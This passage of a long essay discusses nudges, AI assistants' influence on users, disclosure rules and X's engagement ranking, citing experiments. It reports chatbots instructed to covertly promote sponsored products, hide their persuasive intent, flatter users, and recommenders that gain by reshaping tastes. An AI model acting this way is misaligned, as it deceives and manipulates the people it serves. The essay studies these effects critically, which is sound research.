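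Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and found an average effect of 0.04 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The corrected data supported a zero and a nonzero average effect about equally, so the paper did not show that nudges fail, although its title is easily misread that way. When the team used only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average rose to 0.11 SD, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that provide information, the corrected average was zero, with strong evidence against any average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12 or 0.23 SD, depending on the method, and the evidence was inconclusive.

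Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 SD. They put more weight on the variation in effects than on the averages. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the studies' effects would lie within one standard deviation of 0.08, although publication bias may itself cause some of that spread. They advised against expecting large and consistent effects from nudges, but named defaults as an exception.

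The research blog Data Colada objected that a single average across such different interventions means little, with or without a correction. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation is important. They had already written in their original letter that some nudges might work even where the average effect is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The reanalyses assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies that many nudges backfired in studies nobody published. It may instead be that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot. Researchers cannot tell from the data which is right. Even assuming a symmetrical curve, Replication Index calculates that the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26 SD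 under Maier and colleagues' model and 0.44 SD under one like Szaszi and colleagues'.

Those figures are less encouraging than they look, because they mostly restate how widely the effects vary. Every bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and the average of that half is about 0.8 times the curve's standard deviation. A canteen manager would get the benefit only if she knew in advance which nudges work, and research is not much help with that. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. After correction, the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the synthesis found no robust way to identify the contexts in which nudges succeed. Most of the meta-analyses were rated low or critically low in quality.

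*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's responses to a nudge depend on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If so, enrolling people in a pension by default mainly helps those who meant to save but never got round to it. This threatens their independence much less than changing what they want would.

Government trials suggest small effects too. A 2022 paper in *Econometrica*, discussed by Data Colada, found that nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic publications but only 1.4 points in government-sponsored trials. Data Colada doubts that such averages are comparable. Still, an effect of 1.4 points would mean 14,000 more people doing what the nudge encourages in a population of a million, which would be useful to a tax office. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized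 behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after correcting for publication bias. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, is more positive about environmental nudges and found significant effects up to 60 days later, though they faded with time.

Defaults probably do change what people choose, but the typical information nudge does little, and the published average effect of 0.43 SD is far too high. This is a problem for Koralus, who cites Maier and colleagues to show that framing effects are not everywhere but also warns that nudging through AI could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". If nudges do almost nothing, more of them is not very alarming, so both points can be right only if AI makes nudges more effective or finds the ones that already work.

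### Hypernudges and choice engines

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to the individual, using data about how that person and many others have behaved. Unlike a canteen manager, who arranges the salads once for everybody, a food delivery app can rearrange its menu for each customer every time she opens it and keep the arrangements that led her to order.

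The app's operator can find out which nudges work by testing them, without needing a theory, so a near-zero average effect is little reassurance. Suppose true effects average 0.04 SD and have a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly what Replication Index derives from Maier and colleagues' model. An operator who picks a nudge at random can expect an effect of 0.04 SD, while one who tests twenty and keeps the best can expect about 0.6 SD. The real advantage would be smaller, because twenty versions of one banner will differ less than 447 assorted experiments do, and imprecise tests will sometimes pick the wrong version.

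Sunstein sees personalisation as a way to improve nudges. Koralus describes research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, who were supposed to benefit most. People without that problem responded more strongly and disliked the labels. In a 2024 paper on "choice engines", Sunstein suggests that AI could solve such problems by personalising help, so that only people who would benefit from a warning get one. He adds that people would have to watch for illegitimate aims, manipulation and bias.

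Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that shows them gruesome warnings they dislike. He concludes that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the AI. That inference is hasty. People pay for apps that lock them out of social media, and a man who wants to drink less might well ask his assistant to nag him. If he chose the goal and can turn the nagging off, the assistant is carrying out his own plan. Koralus's objection applies when a company or government picks the goal. It is also harder for the public to hold either to account when each person sees different nudges.

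The number of decisions is a bigger change than the personalisation. Most people deal with a pension default a few times in their lives, but an assistant may help with what they eat, buy and read every day. Koralus argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant involved in nearly all of them could therefore change people's standards, as the shortlisting software might change the hiring manager's. It could also keep leaving out options that its model of the world ranks badly, giving people fewer chances to find out if the model is wrong. And if millions of users depend on the same criteria, outsiders will try to exploit those criteria. Agencies already sell businesses help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

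An assistant can also influence people in a direction that nobody planned. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their allocation. The recommendations came from two OpenAI models given identical information in 2024, but one recommendation was considerably riskier than the other. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios, with no detectable improvement in expected return for the risk taken. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice.

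Participants kept much of their own judgement. Nineteen per cent changed nothing, and those who revised made about half the suggested adjustment on average. But the amount of risk they took depended partly on which model produced their advice, and nobody had told them which one it was.

### A pension, a food app and a leading question

Suppose an employer enrols new staff in an index fund at 5% of salary and sends them a one-page letter telling them so, with a form for leaving. This is a nudge, and also steering, since the employer picked the outcome. The default relies on inertia and gives staff no reason to save, although the letter might. Because the employer is open about it, the arrangement isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account. On Klenk's account, it is manipulation if the employer chose a default because it works whether or not staff see why saving is wise. Klenk doesn't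 think being manipulative makes the arrangement wrong, so the two accounts differ here more over whether to call it manipulation than over whether it is acceptable.

Now suppose the employer chose a fund that charges 1% a year over one that charges 0.2% because the provider pays it a commission, which the letter doesn't mention. On savings of £100,000, the difference is £800 a year. The form looks the same as before, but staff naturally assume that the employer chose the fund for their benefit. They cannot allow for an incentive they don't know about, so the employer is now manipulating them on either account.

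A food app's "most popular near you" banner is harder to classify. If the claim is true, it gives a hungry customer a real but weak reason to choose the restaurant, since a busy restaurant is more likely to have fresh food and decent cooking. It is also a nudge, because it makes one restaurant stand out and draws on people's tendency to follow others. If the claim is false, the company is deceiving her. But the company could also adjust what counts as "near" until the restaurant that pays it the highest commission comes top. The banner would then be true but still manipulative, because she would take it as information about what her neighbours like, when the company chose it for the commission.

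In the hypernudge version, the app tries "most popular near you", "only two left" and "arrives in 20 minutes", and finds that the first works on this customer on Friday nights. Nobody at the company knows why. She might be tired and easily swayed on Fridays, or she might have friends round and want something reliable. If hiding has to be intentional, the hidden-influence account has trouble with this case, because no one set out to exploit her tiredness or conceal that they were doing so. Klenk's account fits the case better, because the company was careless in his sense when it adopted a method that keeps whatever sells, without regard to whether it shows her any reason to order.

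A leading question from an assistant can influence a user without changing her options. Suppose a voter asks for help thinking about the rent cap, and the assistant replies, "How will tenants cope when landlords sell up?" The question assumes that landlords will sell. If the voter doesn't notice, she may come to believe this without having seen any evidence. That makes the question a form of trickery, at least if someone designed it to have that effect. The question "What do you expect landlords to do if the cap passes?" raises the same issue but leaves the answer to her. It is closer to persuasion because it points her to a consideration she can assess.

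An assistant could also steer the voter by omission, as the mattress salesman did with his dozen fair questions. It might ask neutrally worded questions about landlords, building and repairs, but never ask what happens to current tenants without a cap. If the developer secretly arranged this, it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. If the pattern emerged from training and nobody checked for it, Klenk's charge of carelessness fits better. The voter could guard against both by asking the assistant for the best questions on the other side, but she would first need some reason to suspect that they were missing.

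## Opacity, and whether disclosure restores independent judgement

If the developer told the voter how her assistant chooses questions, or on whose behalf, she would have a reason to suspect that some were missing. Many proposals for protecting users, and much of European law, rely on such disclosure. How much it helps depends on what she cannot see and what she could do about it if she knew.

### Four kinds of opacity

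A system is opaque to a user if she cannot know how, or for what purpose, it selected what it shows her. Sometimes the company keeps the method secret. A food delivery app's engineers can look up how much a restaurant's commission counts towards its place in the list, but customers can't. Companies have some honest reasons for secrecy, since a spammer who knew the exact formula for a feed could write posts to fit it.

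A method can also be too complex for anyone to interpret. When an assistant recommends an insurance plan, it uses billions of numbers set during training. Even if the developer published all of them, readers couldn't tell why the assistant picked that plan. The user can ask for reasons, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe the computation behind the recommendation.

An undisclosed purpose is a separate problem, because it can mislead people even when the method is simple. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a Kindle book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% chose one. Among people talking to an AI shopping assistant instructed to promote those books,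 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of this group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the assistant to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed a bias. Concealment reduced the share choosing a sponsored book to 40.7%, but this was still far higher than with the search engine.

Finally, personalisation can leave people with no shared experience to compare. Koralus points out that if one shopper sees a warning about sugar and her neighbour doesn't, they have no common starting point for arguing about the policy. In the extreme case, everyone gets different nudges and shares only a generic notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". Koralus expects such a notice to give the public about as much control as a cookie banner. He concludes that personalised nudging fails Sunstein's own test, which requires officials to be transparent.

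Koralus slightly overstates the problem by calling this conflict inherent. Researchers can set up hundreds of test accounts and compare what each one receives, and a regulator can demand records of who saw what. But while anyone in a canteen can see where the salads are, the public has to rely on these specialists to notice differences in what people are shown.

### The argument from opacity

The case that opacity weakens independent reasoning runs roughly as follows:

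1. People can discount an influence only if they know of it.
2. Opaque systems hide their influence.
3. So people cannot discount the influence of opaque systems.
4. So judgements formed with the help of such systems are less their own.

People can resist an influence without knowing about it. A shopper who writes a list before going to the supermarket, and sticks to it, is protected from displays she never notices. But to correct for a particular influence, people need to know its direction and size, not just that it exists. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, its owner can subtract two. If he knows only that it may be wrong, he can trust it less, but he still doesn't know the temperature. Similarly, a notice that an AI system may be biased can lead users to trust it less, but it doesn't tell them how to correct for the bias.

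Knowing about an influence may also not be enough to resist it. The daughter in Barnhill's example knew exactly what her father was doing and cancelled her trip to New York anyway. The argument requires only that knowledge be necessary for discounting an influence, but disclosure works as a remedy only if knowledge is also close to sufficient.

The premise that opaque systems hide their influence is also too broad. Most drivers could not explain how a satnav calculates a route, but they know it is supposed to find a fast one and can allow for that. A hidden influence also does not always make a judgement less a person's own. A secret formula might put a good article about rent caps at the top of someone's feed. On Koralus's account, the reader's new opinion is his own if it would survive any appropriate question.

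A more general objection is that human advisers are opaque too. An experienced doctor may recognise a serious rash without being able to say how. People also have little insight into their own minds. They make choices for reasons they never notice, then give sincere but wrong explanations. If opacity alone made a judgement less one's own, nobody would ever have had a judgement of their own.

This argument answers the complaint about complexity itself, but it is weaker against hidden purposes, because patients have a fair idea of what doctors want and some protection if a doctor takes a drug company's money. A person's own mind, however obscure, isn't paid by anyone else. Patients of the same doctor can also compare the advice they get, which is harder when an assistant advises each person differently. The argument from opacity therefore holds mainly for undisclosed purposes and personalisation,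 and for secret methods that conceal either one.

### Nudges announced to their targets

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, telling people about a nudge should weaken it. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms that record what treatment people would want if they became too ill to decide. Participants were randomly given forms that either accepted or rejected life-prolonging treatments by default. According to Carnegie Mellon University, half learned about the defaults beforehand and half afterwards, and then everyone filled in the forms again without defaults. The original defaults still influenced their final choices about specific treatments, whether or not they had known in advance. The defaults did not affect people's general preference about comfort, apparently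 because it was too firm to change.

Other experiments mostly agree. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). That advantage is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias put it just below zero, a third raised it to 0.40, and it disappeared among studies that also had a no-nudge group. Some of the announcements asked participants to help the researchers, which would itself be persuasive. Still, the results give little support to Bovens.

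About 88% of the effects came from defaults, and only two came from field experiments. In one of those, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a shop sold about as much fresh fruit when it disclosed the health purpose of its nudge as when it didn't. But its message didn't mention that anyone had rearranged the products.

People may also not take in what a disclosure tells them. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in several studies about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had seen. In two experiments with a preselected option, about a third of people noticed the preselection unprompted, and nearly 60% did when a message pointed it out. In another, 71% of students spotted an unannounced default. So the groups that researchers call "transparent" and "covert" may differ little in what they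 know. The clearest exception to the usual finding was a charity experiment in which disclosure cut the share of people giving away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%.

A nudge that still works when everyone understands the disclosure isn't necessarily overriding anyone's judgement. An employee who reads that her employer has enrolled her in a pension to encourage saving may think this sensible and stay enrolled. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more likely to go along with digital defaults when the designer disclosed them openly, possibly because they appreciated the honesty. To find out whether disclosure restored independent judgement, researchers would need to know whether people endorse the choice for their own reasons, but most of these experiments record only what people chose.

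### Labels and warnings for AI

The simplest disclosure is that a message came from an AI system. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the change in support differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

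Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But people can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion, so their ratings are weak evidence of how much it influenced them.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. People moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without any disclosure and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, along with the text of those instructions, which told it not to reveal its aim. This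 group moved only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of them knew they were talking to an AI, including those who saw no label. They hadn't known the AI's purpose, however, and once they did, they viewed the campaign less favourably and supported stronger penalties against it.

People may not need to know the details of an influence to guard against it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing or another political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may select information to suit one side. The warning reduced attitude change by about 48% (interval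 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. This is surprising if people resist influence by correcting for a bias in a known direction, so they may simply have become more guarded.

Warnings have been much less effective with AI writing assistants. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed up the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in a 2026 *Science Advances* paper, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw autocomplete suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point more supportive of them, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The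 shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The suggestions also had more effect than a plain list of the same arguments, so the information in them can't explain the whole result.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant's suggestions were biased, and others learned immediately afterwards. Both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of people who had no warning. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. People may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written,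 but the experiments weren't designed to find the cause and measured only short-term effects.

Warnings seem to do little to reduce the influence of flattery too. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel of theirs with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but that helps them little if they still believe the flattery. The warning did not detectably change how far they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, since the interval for the effect on people's belief that they were right ran from a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations to an increase of 0.03.

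Salvi and colleagues also tested disclosure on their book buyers. They told one group that the assistant would promote some of the books, and labelled each of those "Sponsored". In this group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people who got no warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers later explained the whole experiment and gave everyone a second chance to swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups whose assistant was told to promote sponsored books, including the warned group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. Either they really liked the books, or the explanation came too late to undo the assistant's influence.

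These experiments used different models, topics and wordings, so comparisons between them are tentative. Warnings seem to help when someone can argue back, for example by questioning the claims a chatbot makes in defence of a policy. They also helped in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI's advice and could look at the samples themselves. But a reader can't learn from a "Sponsored" label which unsponsored book she would have preferred. And a warning about autocomplete may come too late for someone who has already put the biased argument into her own words.

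Even when warnings reduce persuasion, they may not improve judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies they studied, both Labour-leaning and Conservative-leaning. The chatbot presumably had a stronger case for some policies than for others. If a warning makes people resist good and bad arguments alike, it protects them from manipulation but also makes them somewhat stubborn. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in generative AI, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't test whether warned users could still learn from an honest chatbot.

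### What X's published code reveals

A company can also disclose its method to everybody. Twitter, as X was then called, published much of the code behind its recommended feed in March 2023. Readers could see how the software gathered, scored and filtered candidate posts, and how much weight it gave to predicted likes and replies. The company held back its training data, trained models, the code for recommending adverts and some of the code for fighting abuse.

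Soon after Twitter published the code, outsiders found labels in it that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and removed them. Publication had revealed labels that users would want to ask about, but without the data nobody outside the company could check the engineers' explanation.

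X published the code for a new recommendation system in January 2026. A model based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, predicted how each user would respond to each post, and X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature. The code listed the responses the model predicted, including likes, blocks and reports, and showed that a post's score was a weighted sum of these predictions. The January release left out the weights and the trained model in use on the site. A reader could therefore learn that a likely block counts against a post, but not how many likely replies would offset it.

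Publishing code mainly addresses secret methods, and it does so less well as companies replace written rules with trained models. Anyone can read a rule that demotes posts containing links, but a model that has learned to demote them has no such line in its code. The weights matter for a different reason, because they record what the company wants more of and so are the closest thing in the software to a statement of purpose. Published code also doesn't show a user what her neighbour's feed contains, or prove that the site is running the version she has read.

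### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily from the page where the ranking appears. The article addresses secrecy about methods and, to some extent, purposes, but a summary is enough to comply. The platform doesn't have to publish code or weights, or explain why a particular user saw a particular post.

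Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The alternative could be chronological, or it could show everyone in a country the same popular posts. In the second case, people who switched would have something in common to discuss. Anyone could also compare the two versions to see what profiling adds. This partly answers Koralus, although few people may ever look at the alternative.

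Companies can weaken the right by making the switch inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling on an urgent claim by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from returning them to the profiled one. In June 2025 the European Commission made binding a set of commitments from the shopping site AliExpress that included more transparent recommendations. That December it fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not over its feed. In January 2026 it extended a separate investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems, including the change to Grok.

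Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems, including assistants, to ensure that people know when they are dealing with one. This disclosure is close to the label that had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, and it does not reveal the system's method or purpose.

Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act, in force since February 2025, imposes a ban rather than a duty to disclose. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million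 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban comes closest to addressing undisclosed purposes, but only in serious cases. An assistant that secretly promoted a sponsored e-book would probably not cause enough harm to breach it, though it could breach other consumer law.

None of these articles requires a chatbot's operator to tell users that the chatbot has been instructed to change their minds, which is the disclosure that halved persuasion in the British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient. Those rules don't cover chatbots. An operator could also lie about the chatbot's instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any disclosure to be binding and open to audit.

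## What ranking by engagement selects

On 13 August 2026 X released the working weights that were missing from the code it released in January, according to Antipov's Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Anyone can use these weights to work out roughly what kind of post engagement-based ranking favours. To find out whether users want that kind of post, researchers have asked them.

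### How a post gets its score

The standard scoring rule is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

A post's score is a sum with one term for each action the model predicts. Each term uses the estimated probability that a particular user will take that action, so the same post can score high for one user and low for another.

Twitter's 2023 weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Suppose two posts about the rent cap compete for a place in someone's feed. One summarises what the cap would change, and the model gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The other calls everyone who supports the cap a parasite, and has a 3% chance of each. Leaving out the other terms,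 their scores are:

summary: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12

insult: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.42

The insult scores much higher, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The formula doesn't account for why someone replies, so a grateful reply and an abusive one add the same amount to a post's score.

Twitter's weights multiply the predicted chances of replies and likes, not actual replies and likes, so they don't mean that Twitter considered one reply as good as 27 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, explains that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. If a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, the 2023 weights make the two contribute about equally. The insult scores higher because its chance of a reply is unusually high. A post with three times the score doesn't necessarily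 reach three times as many people. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other over time.

By August 2026 X had cut the weight of a reply to 5 and kept the weight of a like at 0.5. The summary would now score 0.075 and the insult 0.165, a smaller gap than before. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so an insult from such an account would score 0.12, still more than the summary's 0.075. If the user and the author follow each other, however, the reply weight for an original post rises to 20, which rewards both friendly conversation and quarrels between acquaintances.

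The model makes about sixty predictions, and some of the others could reverse the result. In August, a predicted click on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2. The insult would lose its lead if it were 0.21 percentage points more likely than the summary to get that click. Each second the user is predicted to spend on a post adds 0.004, so at face value twenty seconds of reading add more than all the summary's likes and replies. A careful explanation can therefore do well if people read it.

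X keeps adjusting these numbers. Mick, an X user who follows the code releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December a like counted for 0.708 and "not interested" for −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts written to attract replies, and its code describes a rule against counting the replies those posts are predicted to get. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force. Even if it was, it might not catch the insult, which doesn't ask anyone to reply.

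### Two selves with one feed

Economists usually prefer to infer what people want from what they do, an approach called revealed preference, because saying you want something takes no commitment. A shopper may say she loves brown bread, but her purchases are better evidence of what she wants. Engagement-based ranking applies the same reasoning to clicks and replies. But a click takes a fraction of a second, and users often click before they know what they will see.

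In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of this problem in which every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app by weighing what the posts are worth against other uses of the time. Once the app is open, the impulsive self keeps scrolling whenever the next post is tempting, and the reflective self can stop only when the next post isn't tempting.

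In a simplified version, each post has a chance *p* of being tempting, and the user sees an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts after the reflective self has had enough. That is one extra post if half of all posts are tempting, nine if 90% are, and nineteen if 95% are. Suppose a woman opens the app for news of her friends, and this news is worth ten minutes more to her than the time it takes to read. Each extra post wastes a minute. She has a net gain of nine minutes if half the posts are tempting and one minute if 90% are. If 95% are, she has a net loss of nine minutes, and she will delete the app if she realises this.

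A company that measured only her time on the app would see steady improvement until the day she left. Even a company that sincerely wanted to please her could make this mistake if it judged by her behaviour alone. In the model, more scrolling can also mean that the posts have become better, but the company can't tell from the scrolling itself whether they have. Whether she keeps coming back is better evidence, because in the model her reflective self makes that choice.

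The model doesn't show how many real users resemble this woman. It also gives priority to what people want on reflection, which isn't always fair. Someone may thoroughly enjoy silly videos and say he wants fewer of them only because he thinks he should.

### What the audits found

To measure what ranking adds, researchers need to separate it from users' own choices, because someone who follows angry columnists will see a lot of anger in any feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten posts from the algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came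 from.

Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random algorithmic post would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63 times in 100. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 SD. Among political posts alone, the differences were 0.75 SD for anger expressed and 0.37 SD for anger felt. Posts in the algorithmic feed were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents.

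Milli and her team predicted that the engagement-ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, since companies want users to return. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety. When asked about each post whether they wanted to see others like it, they rated the posts the algorithm chose slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but the political posts it chose lower (−0.18 SD).

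These figures measure reactions to individual posts at one moment, so they don't establish any lasting effect on attitudes. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and had to rate posts they might normally have scrolled past. But the comparison may understate ranking's long-term effect. People find accounts to follow through the algorithmic feed, and authors learn to write what it promotes, so ranking also influences the chronological feed.

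In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers then checked which of those posts X's algorithm was more likely to put in the "For You" feed.

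They compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30, while the values that the algorithm amplified ran weakly in the reverse direction, at −0.15. People had followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those accounts that fitted users' values less well.

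The average combines very different results for the two parties. The figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, following rules and security, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A post can therefore conflict with a reader's values without expressing outrage, as a calm post praising tradition would for someone who ranks tradition last.

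Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values well. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values on average (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X weights them heavily. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore be causing the algorithm to show her more posts like it, which gives her more to argue with. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates this finding when it says that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That isn't true of likes or reposts.

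The evidence on replies is also limited. It comes from 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The study was observational, so it did not test the feedback loop experimentally. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why the mismatch was greater for Democrats (Gault, 2026, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*). X may carry more right-wing posts, or Democrats may be more willing to argue with posts they dislike.

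An experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, described by one of them in ProMarket, gives more direct evidence that hostility raises engagement. For six weeks in 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube had a browser extension installed. For a random group, it hid posts and comments that a classifier predicted at least two people in ten would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations in that group, and on Facebook people spent about 9% less time a day. They made up for some of this drop on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

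One detail of this experiment is evidence against a fast feedback loop. People can't reply to posts they never see, so the rankings should have adjusted as if these users had lost interest in toxic posts. But the platforms kept selecting as many toxic posts for them as before. Six weeks may have been too short, or other signals may have outweighed the missing replies. Ignoring insults for a few weeks may not be enough to remove them from a feed.

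### When changing the user pays

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes stay fixed while the algorithm learns them. But tastes respond to what people see, and a system that plans ahead could get more engagement by changing them.

Suppose a man sees 100 posts a day. He clicks on 5% of posts about local news and 3% of posts about feuds between celebrities, but after a month of seeing feuds he would get hooked and click on 12% of them. A system that maximises today's clicks will show him local news and get about 300 clicks in two months. A system that maximises clicks over the whole two months will show him feuds and get about 450, with 90 in the first month and 360 in the second. Nobody has to program the second system to change his tastes, because it gets the most clicks by changing them.

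Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and two colleagues studied this incentive in 2022. They proposed predicting how a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalising shifts beyond those that would have happened without it. In their simulations, recommenders trained with such a penalty kept users engaged without manipulating them.

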